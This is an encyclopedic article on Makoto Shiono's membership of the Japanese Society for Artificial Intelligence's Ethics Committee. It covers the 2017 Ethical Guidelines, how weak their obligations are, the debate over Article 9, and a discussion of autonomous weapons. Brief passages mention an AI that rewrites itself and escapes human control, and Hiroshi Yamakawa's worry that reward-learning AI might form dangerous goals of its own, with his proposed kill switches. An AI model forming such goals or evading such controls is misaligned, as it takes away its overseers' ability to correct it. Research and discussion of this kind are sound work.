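# Makoto Shiono on the Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

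## What is the JSAI Ethics Committee, and who is Makoto Shiono?

Makoto Shiono is a Japanese business strategist and investor. He runs Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. (IGPI), a Tokyo consultancy and investment firm. In the 2010s he sat on the Ethics Committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's learned society of AI researchers. JSAI set up the committee in 2014 to discuss the good and bad effects of AI on society and share that discussion with the public. In February 2017 JSAI issued the committee's main work, nine articles of Ethical Guidelines for JSAI members.

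Most of the committee's members were AI researchers writing for other AI researchers. Shiono's job was advising companies and investing in them. A strategist is an unusual member for such a committee, because companies largely decide which AI products reach the public and a learned society has little say over those decisions. But his experience was useful if the committee wanted to know how a page of principles would work outside a university. The record of what he said there is short, consisting mainly of a few questions about binding force and autonomous weapons that he asked at a public session in May 2017.

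### Shiono's career

IGPI promoted Shiono from managing director to chief executive on 17 December 2025. According to IGPI's *Appointment of Makoto Shiono as CEO* (2025), he has advised a wide range of companies and institutions on strategy, mergers and acquisitions, and has 20 years of experience in private equity, which involves buying stakes in companies that mostly do not trade on a stock exchange. He also serves on several government committees, is an external director of three other companies, and has written books on business, law and AI. Besides its advisory work, IGPI also invests in companies and then helps to manage them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Industrial Growth Platform (IGPI)*.

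Shiono has a BA in political science from Keio University's Faculty of Law and an LLM, a master's degree in law, from Washington University in St. Louis, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' profile *Makoto Shiono*. The Institute is a Tokyo think tank where he heads the emerging technologies group. IGPI describes the Keio degree less exactly as a BA in law, which makes his legal training easy to overstate. An older Institute profile adds that he belonged to a research group on American politics at Keio. The newer profile also gives his title at the IGPI Group as "Co-Managing Director & CLO", initials that usually stand for chief legal officer. Neither Institute profile describes him as a scholar of law.

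The other posts in the two profiles are in finance and policy. Shiono has been chief investment officer of JBIC IG Partners, an investment firm, and a director of JB Nordic Ventures in Finland. He has also sat on Cabinet Office panels on intellectual property, technical standards and competition in digital markets. Most of these entries are undated, so it is hard to tell how much of this work he had done before he joined the committee.

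### How the committee began

Two accounts of the committee's origin appear in JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017), the detailed Japanese report of the public session at which Shiono spoke. In the first, Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo AI researcher who then chaired the committee, told the audience that the society had founded it in 2014, under its then president Hitoshi Matsubara, because public attention to AI was growing.

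The second came from a member of the public, in a comment the organisers collected through an online form before the session. The commenter mentioned a story that the committee had started with "the cover problem", and wanted the committee to clarify its position on freedom of expression. The cover of the first 2014 issue of the society's journal had shown a robot in the shape of a young woman holding a broom, and critics attacked the picture as sexist.

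The second account is weak evidence, since the commenter was repeating something heard elsewhere and Matsuo left the cover out of his short history. But the dates fit, and the two accounts could both be true, because a public row over a magazine cover is one form that growing attention can take. If the cover did play a part, the society's first embarrassment came from how AI researchers present their field to the public, and had little to do with what any AI system could do. A committee whose job is largely to talk with the public would be a sensible response to that.

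The early meetings went slowly. Matsuo recalled that the members argued repeatedly over what "AI ethics" was without reaching agreement, and struggled even to agree on what AI was. They eventually settled for a narrower statement of ethics for researchers, which could serve as a base for the rest. The committee had reached its twelfth meeting by July 2017, according to JSAI's online list of meetings, *倫理委員会の開催* (2016).

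The committee went public in June 2016. JSAI's *お知らせ*, the site's page of notices, dates the website's launch to 6 June and the release of a Draft Code of Ethics, the forerunner of the Ethical Guidelines, to 7 June. On 9 June the committee posted its slides from an open discussion at the society's annual conference. One set, JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), gives the mission as making AI's positive and negative effects on society clear as concepts, sharing them with society and discussing them.

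The committee gave its reasons for acting in the same slides, under a heading that translates roughly as "sense of crisis and awareness of the problem". It wrote that the ethical questions are very hard because AI has no clear definition and forecasts of technical progress vary. It added that, during the AI boom, people outside the AI community might at any moment publish something like "three laws of AI" without careful thought. (The phrase echoes the Three Laws of Robotics, which bind the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.) The committee wanted to keep the subject from becoming a convenient political or marketing tool. It reasoned that researchers therefore had to understand that the world works this way and be able to make themselves heard in public. A code of ethics for researchers was one concrete proposal they could offer for people to judge.

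This could be read as a profession protecting its own authority. The committee warned that people outside the AI community might write careless rules, but did not raise the possibility that AI researchers might do so too. However, it also presented its own text as a draft and asked for objections, which counts against that reading. The worry about marketing is also interesting because companies are the most likely to use ethics as marketing, and Shiono's clients were companies. But nothing on the slides connects the worry to him or any other member.

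By February 2017 the emphasis had shifted slightly. In a statement published with the finished guidelines, Matsuo (2017) described the committee's mission as reflecting "the various voices in society" on AI's effects, learning from the public and having a continuous dialogue with it. Matsuo still wrote that the committee had a duty to lead the discussion within Japan because of its members' expertise.

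### Who sat on it

JSAI listed nine committee members on the June 2016 slides. Five were AI researchers: Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Koichi Hori and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University.

The other four came from outside AI research. Satoshi Hase is a science fiction and fantasy novelist (the society's English report of the 2017 session gives the name as Takashi Hase). Katsue Nagakura is a science writer. Arisa Ema, also of the University of Tokyo, works in science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. According to the World Economic Forum's *Arisa Ema*, Ema also co-founded a separate study group on AI and society, called Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility, in 2014, the year the committee began. The fourth was Shiono,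 affiliated with IGPI.

Four outsiders among nine members is a lot for a learned society's committee, and slightly at odds with the fear of rules from outside the field. Apparently the members did not mind outsiders helping to write the rules, as long as AI researchers were involved too. The slides list the novelist and the professors in the same way, by name and affiliation, and do not label Shiono or anyone else "external".

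Shiono was a member of the committee by June 2016. The slides give no joining dates, so he may have been there from the start in 2014 or joined later. He was on the panel at the public session of 24 May 2017, but that alone does not prove he was still a member, because the panel also included two AI researchers who were not on the 2016 list and a guest from the engineering body IEEE. The Institute of Geoeconomics' profile of him is stronger evidence, since it states that he took part in drafting the 2017 guidelines as a member of the committee.

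JSAI's *お知らせ*, a later page of the same notices, records that the committee updated its roster and posted a greeting from a new chair on 6 August 2018. It is uncertain whether Shiono stayed on through that change. The Institute of Geoeconomics mentions the committee only in connection with the 2017 text, and IGPI left it out of the 2025 announcement. The committee continued, and JSAI was still posting its news in June 2026. Shiono can safely be described as a member in 2016 and during the drafting of the guidelines.

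### Three senses of "AI and ethics"

All nine members from the 2016 list took part in the May 2017 session, seven as panellists and two, Ema and Nagakura, as moderators. Roughly half the audience came from outside the society. Ema opened with a talk that distinguished three things people mean when they use "AI" and "ethics" together. JSAI published an English version of the talk.

*Research ethics* concerns how researchers in any field behave, including their responsibility to society and misconduct such as faking results. *AI ethics* concerns the technology and its consequences. Ema included the principles and governance that determine how people should develop AI, as well as its social, legal and economic effects. *Ethical AI* means an AI that itself acts ethically. Ema suggested that trying to build one makes people reconsider what rights and autonomy are, and how humans and machines relate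 to each other.

A self-driving car illustrates the differences. An engineer who hides bad test results violates research ethics. AI ethics covers who pays when the car hits a pedestrian and what happens to taxi drivers. Ethical AI concerns whether the car's software could follow a moral rule the way a decent driver does.

Ema borrowed the scheme from neuroethics, where scholars distinguish the ethics of neuroscience (what we may do to a brain) from the neuroscience of ethics (what a brain does when it makes a moral judgment). The parallel is loose because neuroscientists study moral judgment that already exists in people, while ethical AI in Ema's sense had yet to be built. Matsuo told the same audience that the technology did not yet exist.

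Ema then used the scheme to sort recent documents from governments and other bodies. The society's Ethical Guidelines fell mostly under research ethics, but their last article covers the conduct of AI itself and so belongs to ethical AI. A report from Japan's Cabinet Office addressed AI's effects on society in response to public anxiety. Two foreign documents covered AI ethics broadly and also touched on ethical AI: the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and Ethically Aligned Design, IEEE's 138 pages of recommendations. Ema said that the further a document moves from research ethics, the more the discussion has to include people other than engineers.

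That remark is directly relevant to the committee's membership. Five AI researchers are well placed to write down how AI researchers should behave, but much less so to settle questions of liability, employment or arms control. Shiono asked questions of this second kind later in the session, about binding force and weapons.

One member of the public suggested through the online form that the committee bring in legal scholars and ethics specialists, and pointed to IEEE, whose initiative drew on a wider mix of people. Another commenter asked for more dialogue with the society's own members, not only with the public.

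The complaint was partly unfair about ethicists. Matsuo had already written in February that ethics specialists had sent in important comments on the draft. Commenting is a weaker role than helping to write, but the committee had at least asked them. The complaint looks stronger about law. Matsuo mentioned no legal scholars among those who had commented, and the 2016 list contains none. The closest thing to legal expertise in either profile or list is Shiono's master's degree in law (LLM), and a consultant with that degree is not the kind of expert the critic meant. The lack mattered because the committee was already getting into legal questions. In the same February statement, Matsuo brought up the EU debate over whether robots should have legal personhood.

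## What do the 2017 Ethical Guidelines ask, and do they bind anyone?

The Ethical Guidelines ask JSAI's members to work for the benefit of humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, treat people fairly, keep AI safe, be honest about its limits, warn the public of its dangers and keep talking with the public. Article 9 asks the same of any AI that is to become a member of society. The guidelines barely bind anyone. The text contains no penalty or complaints procedure, and the society's board softened several of the duties before approving it.

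### From draft code to guidelines

The Draft Code of Ethics of June 2016 was much stricter than the 2017 guidelines. It had ten articles. In the preamble, the committee wrote that the code should apply to all AI researchers and developers, who would pledge to comply with it. JSAI attached a notice that the draft was not the society's official view.

All nine committee members signed an article in the society's journal that September explaining why they had started with people and not machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016) describes the humans who use and develop AI as a more realistic risk than an AI that rewrites itself and escapes human control. The members also said they had wanted something as short and clear as Asimov's three laws, but found the issues too varied for that.

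National media, including the broadcaster NHK, reported on the draft. The committee collected comments at its conference session and then online. On 30 June 2016, JSAI posted replies to the comments from the session. A revised version followed in December.

Matsuo gave two accounts of what happened next. In a statement of 28 February 2017, the day JSAI announced the board's approval, he wrote as if the December version had become the Ethical Guidelines unchanged. He gave a longer account at the public session in May, which JSAI recorded in Japanese. There he said that the editorial committee and the board had commented on the December version, and that the committee had then changed it again. He also recalled that the board had at one point voted the text down, but gave no date or reason. The longer account is probably the better one, since he would have been unlikely to mention the rejection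 when announcing the new document. The English translation came out on 3 May, according to a notice from JSAI (2017).

### Tsuchiya's critique of the draft

The most detailed criticism of the draft came from Shun Tsuchiya (spelled "Tutiya" in Matsuo's English statement), a professor at Japan's National Institution for Academic Degrees and Quality Enhancement of Higher Education, who spoke at the June 2016 session. In slides that JSAI published, Tsuchiya told AI researchers that they were not yet entitled to talk about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they owed society for their results and were only one part of a society that has AI in it. Tsuchiya thought both problems made a code of ethics essential. It would work something like the Hippocratic oath, letting researchers declare that they were not a cult.

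Tsuchiya then sorted the draft's articles into duties people have as citizens (doing no harm, obeying the law, respecting privacy, being fair) and duties that come with expertise (honesty, checking results and warning of dangers, informing the public, accountability, self-improvement). Tsuchiya thought the expert duties overlapped and needed tidying, and that the draft needed a "meta-clause" obliging people to follow the code and make others follow it. Tsuchiya also saw room to reorganise the text around issues specific to AI, and noted "the machine question", philosophers' term for whether machines can have moral duties or claims of their own. The last advice was not to declare anything that could not be carried out, and to put the specifics in a separate set of practical guidelines.

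The committee seems to have taken the tidying seriously. The final text merges the ten articles into seven and adds two new ones, on security and on the conduct of AI itself. After a general opening article, the citizen's duties come first and the expert's mostly afterwards, much as Tsuchiya had sorted them. Tsuchiya's scheme is a plausible explanation for the order. A member of the public asked in May 2017 how the committee had decided it, but the record contains no answer from a panellist.

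The machine question may have influenced Article 9, although Matsuo did not credit Tsuchiya with it. The draft already contained an early form of the idea, because its privacy article covered systems containing AI as well as the people who build them.

The committee did not adopt the meta-clause. It replaced the draft's pledge with a milder sentence and added nothing about making others comply. The final text came closer to following the advice about not declaring the impossible, though this may not have been deliberate. The draft had told researchers to repair any harm they caused unintentionally and to demand an explanation from anyone they found misusing AI. The committee removed both duties, which an individual researcher often could not have carried out. But no practical guidelines accompanied the 2017 text, and one commenter was still asking for a concrete set of questions and answers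 that May.

### The nine articles

Articles 1 to 8 address individual members of JSAI. The Japanese original is the better guide to their meaning, because the English translation uses firmer wording in places.

Under Article 1, members are to contribute to the peace, safety, welfare and public interest of humanity, protect human rights and dignity, and respect cultural diversity. They are also to try to remove threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI.

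Article 2 requires members to respect the laws on research and development, intellectual property, and their contracts and agreements with others. They must not harm others, for example by violating or losing their information or property, or use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly. A company that ships a product despite knowing of a likely side effect does not usually intend the harm, so the rule on using AI would not cover it. Under the draft, researchers also had to minimise the chance of harm and make good any damage they had not intended. If they judged that the law no longer fitted the technology, they were answerable for their actions and the consequences. The final guidelines omit these provisions.

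Under Article 3, on privacy, members have a duty to handle personal information properly and in line with the relevant laws. The draft was stricter. It ruled out using personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent, so a retailer with years of delivery records could not have trained a model on them unless its customers agreed. Under the final text, whether the retailer could do so depends on the law.

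Under Article 4, members should be fair in developing and using AI, recognise that it may bring unfairness and inequality, and take care not to discriminate when developing it. They should also try to let humanity use AI fairly and equally. The draft listed race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation and disability as grounds on which researchers should not discriminate. The final article lists no grounds and includes no test of fairness, so a developer and an employer could easily disagree about whether a product is fair.

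Article 5, on security, was new. Members are to recognise their responsibility for AI's safety and control, and pay attention to safety, controllability and any necessary confidentiality. They are also to try to give users suitable information and warnings.

Under Article 6, members should behave honestly, make no false or unclear claims, and explain the technical limits and problems of the AI they have developed. This could apply in a sales meeting, but only if the person making the claim belongs to JSAI.

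Under Article 7, on accountability, members check the results of the AI they have developed and must warn society about potential dangers. They also try to prevent others from misusing their work and to ensure that people who discover or report misuse do not suffer for it.

Article 8 changed the most in tone between the draft and the final version. In the draft, researchers were to "enlighten" society and argue for what they believed was right wherever the public was mistaken about AI. Under the final article, they are to help the public understand AI, but also to learn earnestly from the public. They are also to keep improving their own abilities and support others who want to do the same.

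### How weak the obligation is

Hideaki Takeda explained at the May 2017 session that phrases meaning "should" had become phrases meaning "endeavour to" during the board's discussions, so that they would not amount to duties. The comparison supports his account, but it also reveals a problem with the official translation, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*.

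| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Final Japanese text | Official English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to human safety | Must remove them | Endeavour to remove them | "Need to eliminate" them |
| Technical limits of AI | Have a duty to explain them | Explain them | "Are obliged to explain" them |
| People who report misuse | Must not suffer for it | Endeavour to see that they do not suffer | Shall suffer no loss |
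| The text as a whole | Pledge to comply | Try to act with it as a guide | "Shall undertake and comply" |

In all four rows, the English is closer to the abandoned draft than to the Japanese the board approved. Perhaps the translator worked from an earlier version or used the usual English of professional codes. Either way, someone who reads only the English will think the guidelines are stricter than they are.

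A few duties remain firm in the Japanese text. Members must respect laws and contracts, not harm others, handle personal information properly and warn society of dangers. Most of these duties add little because the law already requires them. The main exception is the duty to warn society.

In his February statement, Matsuo had ruled out enforcement for the time being, saying there was no pressing plan to check whether papers submitted to the society, or particular research projects, conformed to the guidelines. He left open the possibility of some practical process if most of the public and the members wanted one. Under the Japanese text, the committee can meet to interpret or revise the guidelines, with the board's approval, but nobody has the job of judging a member's conduct.

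The question came up again in May, when someone in the audience asked whether the guidelines would restrict members' research. Matsuo replied that of course they would not, because the society was a free place. But he added that people needed to discuss what was acceptable. Takeda hoped members would accept the guidelines as a "constraint" in a positive sense, unlike a regulation.

Toyoaki Nishida was less comfortable with this. He distinguished a constraint imposed by an institution from one that a person feels inwardly, and said the committee had written the guidelines because researchers should not think only about publishing papers or making money. He said the guidelines need not lead straight to regulation, but that a guideline with no constraint at all would not be quite right either. Nishida's position is more coherent than Matsuo's, since a text that never gives anyone a reason to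 act differently is hard to call a guideline. But an inward constraint works only on people who already care. Takeda later suggested, more concretely, that researchers who create a new technology might have to identify and assess its possible harms. Shiono does not appear in the exchange about restricting research, but he raised the issue of binding force afterwards, about IEEE's document.

Suppose a JSAI member who works for a lender helps build a system that scores loan applicants, and finds that it gives lower scores to people from certain districts even when their repayment records are as good as anyone else's. If the company wants to release the system anyway, the guidelines would do little, because they address members and not firms.

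Article 4 requires the engineer to take care not to discriminate, and Article 6 to be open about the fault. Raising it with a manager would satisfy a good part of both. If the manager overrules the objection, Article 7 says that a member must warn society of potential dangers. But Article 2 says that a member must respect contracts, and the engineer's contract probably includes a promise of confidentiality. The guidelines do not rank the two duties. If the engineer goes public and the company retaliates, the clause on people who report misuse does not bind the company, which is not a member and has not agreed to follow it. The company could also give the project to someone outside JSAI. Unless the score breaks a law, the company can sell it.

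The engineer can at least cite the guidelines, which may have some influence in a company that cares about its standing among AI researchers. Even the draft, which named grounds of discrimination, would have bound only the engineer.

### The argument over Article 9

Under Article 9, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines just as JSAI's members do if it is to become a member of society or something like one. Matsuo said the rule was recursive, so any AI built by such an AI would also have to comply. The committee mainly wanted to get people talking. Matsuo expected readers to wonder whether an AI could follow the guidelines, and hoped this would lead them to ask how the technology works and what ethics is.

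Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of IEEE's ethics initiative, was the guest at the May session. She praised the guidelines for holding researchers and the technology itself to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary. But she doubted that Article 9 made sense. She asked how people could copy human intelligence without fully understanding it, and whether doing so would be good. She also saw a double standard in expecting machines to be rational, moral and responsible like people, when nobody has yet built a machine that can bear responsibility and humans supply the data and algorithms behind its decisions. She asked whether people should treat AI as an equal, a servant or a superior. If the committee meant AI to be a member of society, she thought, it had to give machines duties and responsibilities, which it had not considered. According to JSAI's English summary,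 she also asked about rights.

Matsuo answered by pointing to Japanese culture. He said Japan had Astro Boy, a robot hero of comics and television, and a tradition of countless gods, and that people there had long imagined living alongside robots. He added that Japan had more industrial robots per head than any other country. This explains why the article seemed natural to its authors, but it does not answer Gal, because a public that is fond of robots still has to decide who pays when a robot injures somebody.

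Nishida, who had pushed for the article, gave a more practical reason. AI was beginning to make decisions that affect people's lives and property, as in automated driving and financial trading, while law and custom had developed to deal with humans. Giving AI a social or legal standing, rather like a company's, could make it subject to both. In their 2016 article, which JSAI published, the committee's members had already imagined an "artificial person" alongside the natural and legal persons that the law recognises. Such AIs might compete on safety as companies compete on profit. Nishida's reply is the strongest, but an AI would also need assets or insurance, because suing a company is worthwhile when the company has assets. Otherwise the AI's legal standing might mostly protect the firm that built it.

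The novelist Hase defended the human standard as the best available, because nobody could yet specify anything more ethical than a human. The committee might rewrite Article 9 if AI became more ethical than people, or if researchers found a serious flaw in human thinking that AI could avoid.

Koichi Hori denied that the committee had taken any position on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to humans, and said society as a whole should settle that. He read Article 9 as only raising the question of what people should consider if somebody builds an AI capable of joining society. The wording mostly supports him, because it sets a condition for joining and does not promise that any AI will join. It is odd, though nobody on the panel mentioned it, that an AI must be able to comply with the guidelines when the human members, after the board's changes, need only try to act with them in mind.

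Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the internet company Dwango, later gave Article 9 a more technical meaning. An autonomous AI that learns from rewards can derive goals of its own from the one its designers gave it. Yamakawa wanted kill switches at several levels, along with ways to detect dangerous new goals and stop them from forming. He thought that work would lead back to Article 9 and the problem of giving an AI something like human ethics.

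Near the end, Gal returned to rights and asked whether an AI partner would be free to express itself and make its own decisions. Nishida would allow it to express itself, because it might have something better to suggest, but was unsure who should make the final decision. Hase said that an AI that could not communicate or account for its actions could hardly become a member of society or have the same rights as a human.

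## What has Shiono said about AI ethics, law and companies?

Shiono's clearest statements about AI ethics come from the public session of 24 May 2017. He said that guidelines for AI need a realistic side, that autonomous weapons were an urgent problem, and that Japan had hardly begun to debate them. He also asked whether researchers should have to think about such weapons at all. Eight months earlier, he and the committee's other eight members had signed an article giving their joint views on AI ethics. It raises several legal problems, such as who owns a trained model and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. Shiono gave no view of his own in either the session or the article on what companies owe the public, although that is the subject closest to his job.

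### Does Ethically Aligned Design bind anyone?

At the session, Ema called on Shiono as the designated discussant for IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design. Shiono asked Danit Gal whether the document was binding, and said he thought guidelines for developing AI must also have a realistic side. JSAI's full Japanese record contains no explanation of "realistic". He may have meant that companies should be able to follow the guidelines, or that guidelines should deal with problems that already exist. The second reading fits slightly better, because he immediately went on to discuss weapons.

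Gal replied that the short answer was no and the long answer was yes. Ethically Aligned Design lists problems and recommended practices that nobody has to follow, but IEEE also writes technical standards, which can become binding.

According to JSAI's Japanese summary of the session, Gal answered "no" in the short term and "yes" in the long term, which would be a prediction that the document will bind people one day. In the full record and the English summary, "no" is her short answer and "yes" is her long answer, so that is probably what she said. In that version, any binding force would come from the standards.

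IEEE was already working on ethics standards. *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017), the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's collection of Japanese comments on Ethically Aligned Design, mentions a planned standard called P7000 and six more under discussion. P7000 was to be a model process for handling ethical concerns when designing a system. Companies can usually ignore a technical standard until a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it. For example, a hospital buying diagnostic software could require its supplier to follow P7000. Such requirements work best for procedures, because a customer can check whether a supplier held a review much more easily than whether a product respects human dignity.

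Gal's answer is convincing, but it doesn't address whether companies would want such standards. Ema and Nagakura had asked 44 people that question at workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo that April and May. The published comments give each speaker's line of work but no names. Someone from industry said that consultants work more easily with clients when an approved framework exists. Another industry comment was that a strict standard helps a company whose technology is the only one able to meet it. But a participant from the public sector said that industry was keeping its distance because accepting so much accountability would be like putting a noose around its own neck.

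Nothing shows that Shiono attended, so the remark about consultants may not be his. The comments still help explain his question, because they suggest that what counts as realistic depends on the company. A firm that can already meet a strict standard may want it to be mandatory for everyone, while its competitors would prefer loose advice.

### Autonomous weapons

In the same turn, Shiono said that weapons carrying autonomous AI were under development and that people were debating whether to regulate them, but that there was almost no debate in Japan. He asked Gal what the situation was abroad.

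One workshop participant, who worked in the media, had made the same complaint about Japan. That participant wanted Ethically Aligned Design to start from basic principles about when, if ever, autonomous weapons are acceptable, so that people in Japan would have something to agree or disagree with. The participants had varied opinions when asked. A scholar in the humanities or social sciences disliked the chapter title "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems" because it sounded as if IEEE had already accepted the weapons. Someone from industry thought that homing missiles were already autonomous weapons, so the problem was not specific to AI. A computing researcher was more worried about weapons that use personal data to profile people and attack them. Shiono was probably right that Japan had little public debate, but a lack of opinions does not seem to have been the cause.

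The committee's September 2016 article in JSAI's journal may help explain the silence. The nine members called for an early international discussion about using AI in combat, but remarked in parentheses that such use was unthinkable within Japan, and a country is unlikely to spend much time debating something it considers unthinkable. They also suggested that Japan could build an international reputation for using AI peacefully. However, Japan would first have to decide what counts as peaceful, and that would involve the debate Shiono found missing.

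Gal told Shiono that everyone was worried about autonomous weapons, but that countries had already developed and used them. She came from Israel and had helped develop one during her compulsory military service. She said it was easy to call for a ban, but that some countries would carry on regardless.

This testimony is valuable because it comes from someone who had done the work, but it is weaker as an argument against a ban, because a treaty can restrain the countries that join it even if others stay out. One of the workshop comments mentioned the international bans on anti-personnel landmines and on chemical and biological weapons. Gal did not describe any laws or negotiations, so Shiono learned little about regulation abroad.

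He then said that ethics could not avoid weapons and military matters, but asked whether researchers should have to think that far. In JSAI's milder English summary, he asked how far engineers should be involved. The summary also omits the two opinions he stated most directly, which were about realistic guidelines and the lack of debate in Japan.

Shiono may have meant the question as a provocation, which is part of a discussant's job, or he may have thought that governments should deal with weapons and leave researchers to their research. He opened by saying that ethics cannot avoid the subject, which makes provocation a little more likely, but he did not say which answer he favoured.

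Gal replied that thinking about weapons was a heavy burden for engineers. She would have liked to tell them to stay out of it, but thought they should also be involved. She said that technology was neutral and that an autonomous system could kill or defend, so engineers should work with a clear intention and remember that others might misuse the result. She noted that JSAI's Ethical Guidelines already covered this.

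The word "misuse" is the problem with this reply, because an army that kills enemy soldiers with an autonomous weapon is using it as intended. An engineer asked to help build one therefore has to judge the intended use. The clause in the JSAI guidelines against using AI with the intention of harming others, even indirectly, is more relevant, but a defence engineer could answer that the intention is to protect people.

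### Should researchers build whatever they can?

Gal asked the engineers on the panel whether they should build a technology just because they could. Most of them instead said whether they would.

Hattori said engineers had little choice but to say yes. Most of them firmly believed that their work made society better, and he wanted to look for better ways to use what they built. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at the University of Electro-Communications, said AI was still a tool, so the outcome depended on the user. More autonomous systems would do more damage in the wrong hands, and researchers had to think about how to prevent that, but they could not promise to refrain from building something they were able to build.

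Takeda would build it too, but he was more candid about the reasoning and said Kurihara's position was probably an excuse. Researchers hope a new technology will improve things, but they do not know whether it will.

Yamakawa argued on economic grounds that AI development was almost impossible to stop, because AI was making large profits, companies were reinvesting them, and effective regulation looked difficult. Yamakawa concluded that experts should provide technology that brings benefits and reduces risks. This is a reasonable prediction about the field as a whole, but it does not mean that a particular researcher should take part in a particular project. An engineer can refuse to build a weapon even if somebody else would build it, and if enough engineers refuse, the work becomes slower and more expensive.

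Hori objected that Shiono's question was a bit rough, and said that people should discuss involvement in military work separately for individuals, for a community, for the learned society and for Japan as a whole. He said he would never do military research himself, but he thought that every technology had possible military uses, and that even a program for playing shogi (Japanese chess) could help plan military strategy. He thought the society could ask its members to provide accurate information humbly, to imagine possible misuse as best they can, and to try to prevent it.

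Hori was right that the question needed splitting up, because a researcher can refuse military work for personal reasons without believing that the society should forbid it. But if every technology is dual use, Hori cannot keep his own promise by avoiding certain technologies. He has to look at who is paying for the work and what they want it for. A researcher who works on shogi programs could turn down an army contract and carry on with the same algorithms. One workshop participant had similarly argued that people have to start from the purpose because they cannot sort technology into civilian and military.

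Hori's list also leaves out companies. Many AI engineers work for companies whose managers decide which contracts to accept. An engineer who dislikes a military project may have to choose between doing it and leaving, whatever the learned society recommends. Shiono was better placed than anyone else on the panel to point this out, but the record contains no reply from him to Hori.

Matsuo ended the session by saying he hoped for deeper discussion of national security and AI's autonomy. The committee returned to security at a session in 2018.

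### Legal problems in the 2016 article

Shiono is the sixth of the nine authors named on *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, the article in JSAI's journal. According to a footnote, it draws on the committee's discussions and presents opinions on which the members had broadly agreed. It gives an author's name when mentioning that person's own view, as with Matsuo's argument that combining deep learning with manufacturing could make Japanese industry more competitive. It does not attribute any view to Shiono individually, and his law degree is not enough reason to credit him with the legal passages.

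The members began with creative work, writing that people cannot reliably tell by looking whether a picture came from an AI, a person using AI as a tool, or a person alone. If the law protected all three equally, somebody with a fast enough machine could monopolize a huge amount of intellectual property.

The members were also unsure who would own a model trained on data in which other people hold rights, and what others could do with it. They said that human inventors cannot trace where their ideas came from, but that in machine learning people can trace which data went in and what the model learned from them. They were too optimistic about tracing what the model learned. A developer can keep a list of the training data, but working out which items influenced a particular output is much harder.

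The members suggested a possible "right to be overlooked" in JSAI's journal. They asked whether people might have a right to get away with a few trivial traffic offences if cameras all over a town could detect every one. They also wondered about a right to do slightly bad things, and a right to show one person only one's good side. They thought these could be extensions of existing ideas such as privacy, self-determination and the right to silence. Their precedent was the European "right to be forgotten", which developed in response to search engines.

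The members raised the idea of a right to be overlooked only as a question. It has some basis, because lawmakers often set rules and penalties assuming that the police will miss most minor offences. But such a right may be the wrong remedy. Human leniency depends on which officer is watching and whom the officer likes, so a camera that treats everyone alike could be fairer. If perfect enforcement of a rule seems intolerable, a legislature could relax the rule or lower the fine.

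They also argued that lawmakers had written some laws without considering classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Japan's personal information law covers information that can identify a particular person, but whether information can do so depends on how good the classifier is. A shopkeeper might be unable to identify someone from a photograph of their back, while a company with better software could. The photograph could then become personal information without changing. The members saw the same problem in design law, where a judgment that two products look alike depends on how one measures similarity.

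This is the best of the legal arguments because it applies to ordinary businesses and requires no speculation about future AI. A court could partly address the problem by asking what a company can reasonably do with the data and software it has. But the answer would change as the software improved, so a company that complied one year might break the law the next.

### What the article says about companies

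The members wrote that the driver of a self-driving car was responsible for accidents at the levels of automation then in use. They expected the law to change little up to level 3. They thought that at level 4, where the car has to make finer judgments itself, the manufacturer would sometimes be liable and insurance would have to adapt. This forecast is their plainest statement about corporate liability, but they did not say how to divide the cost.

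The committee members came closest to discussing a company's everyday choices in a passage about persuasion. They considered a seller with so much information about a customer that it knows the customer will certainly buy a product if it is presented in a certain way. They treated whether the seller may present it that way as a question of how far to respect a person's will once technology can control it. They did not answer the question, but said that people who develop or use AI need a proper sense of ethics. Their first step towards that was the Draft Code of Ethics, which was for researchers and developers. It did not address executives or marketing departments as such, though they would normally decide how to present a product.

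They also said little about employers, and assigned no special duty to those that save money by automating work. Citing work by the consultancy McKinsey, they expected AI to remove tasks more often than whole jobs, much as automatic ticket gates changed the work of station staff without abolishing it. They added that a growing economy has more ways to redistribute income than a stagnant one, so it also mattered whether Japan and its companies could use AI to compete. In a footnote, they assigned retraining and the creation of a new safety net to society as a whole.

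Near the end of the article, the members speculated that deep learning might one day measure workers' effort fairly, so that pay could follow effort. That would stop people from living off the work of others, which the members considered the fatal flaw of socialist states, and might make an ideal socialist society possible. They asked whether this was too optimistic. The idea is also hard to reconcile with the right to be overlooked, since an employer who measures effort all day leaves workers little room to slack off. It is surprising that Shiono, an adviser on corporate strategy, signed an article containing this passage, which is a good reason not to treat every sentence in it as his own opinion.

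The note about Shiono at the end of the article lists experience in technology business development, mergers and corporate crisis management. The article does not discuss what a company should do after its AI harms somebody, though his crisis management experience is presumably relevant to that question. Shiono has also written books about AI with Matsuo and a 2020 book on digital technology and international politics, none of them on the committee's behalf.

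## What has the committee said since 2017?

Since 2017 the Ethics Committee has mostly organised discussions of AI ethics. It held a public session on weapons in 2018. In 2019 it issued a statement on machine learning and fairness with two other research groups and founded an award. JSAI published a message on large generative models in 2023 and a proposal for its fortieth anniversary in 2026. Shiono's name does not appear in the reports of the events or in the notices of the award, message and proposal, so there is no reason to credit him with any of them.

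### The 2018 session on weapons

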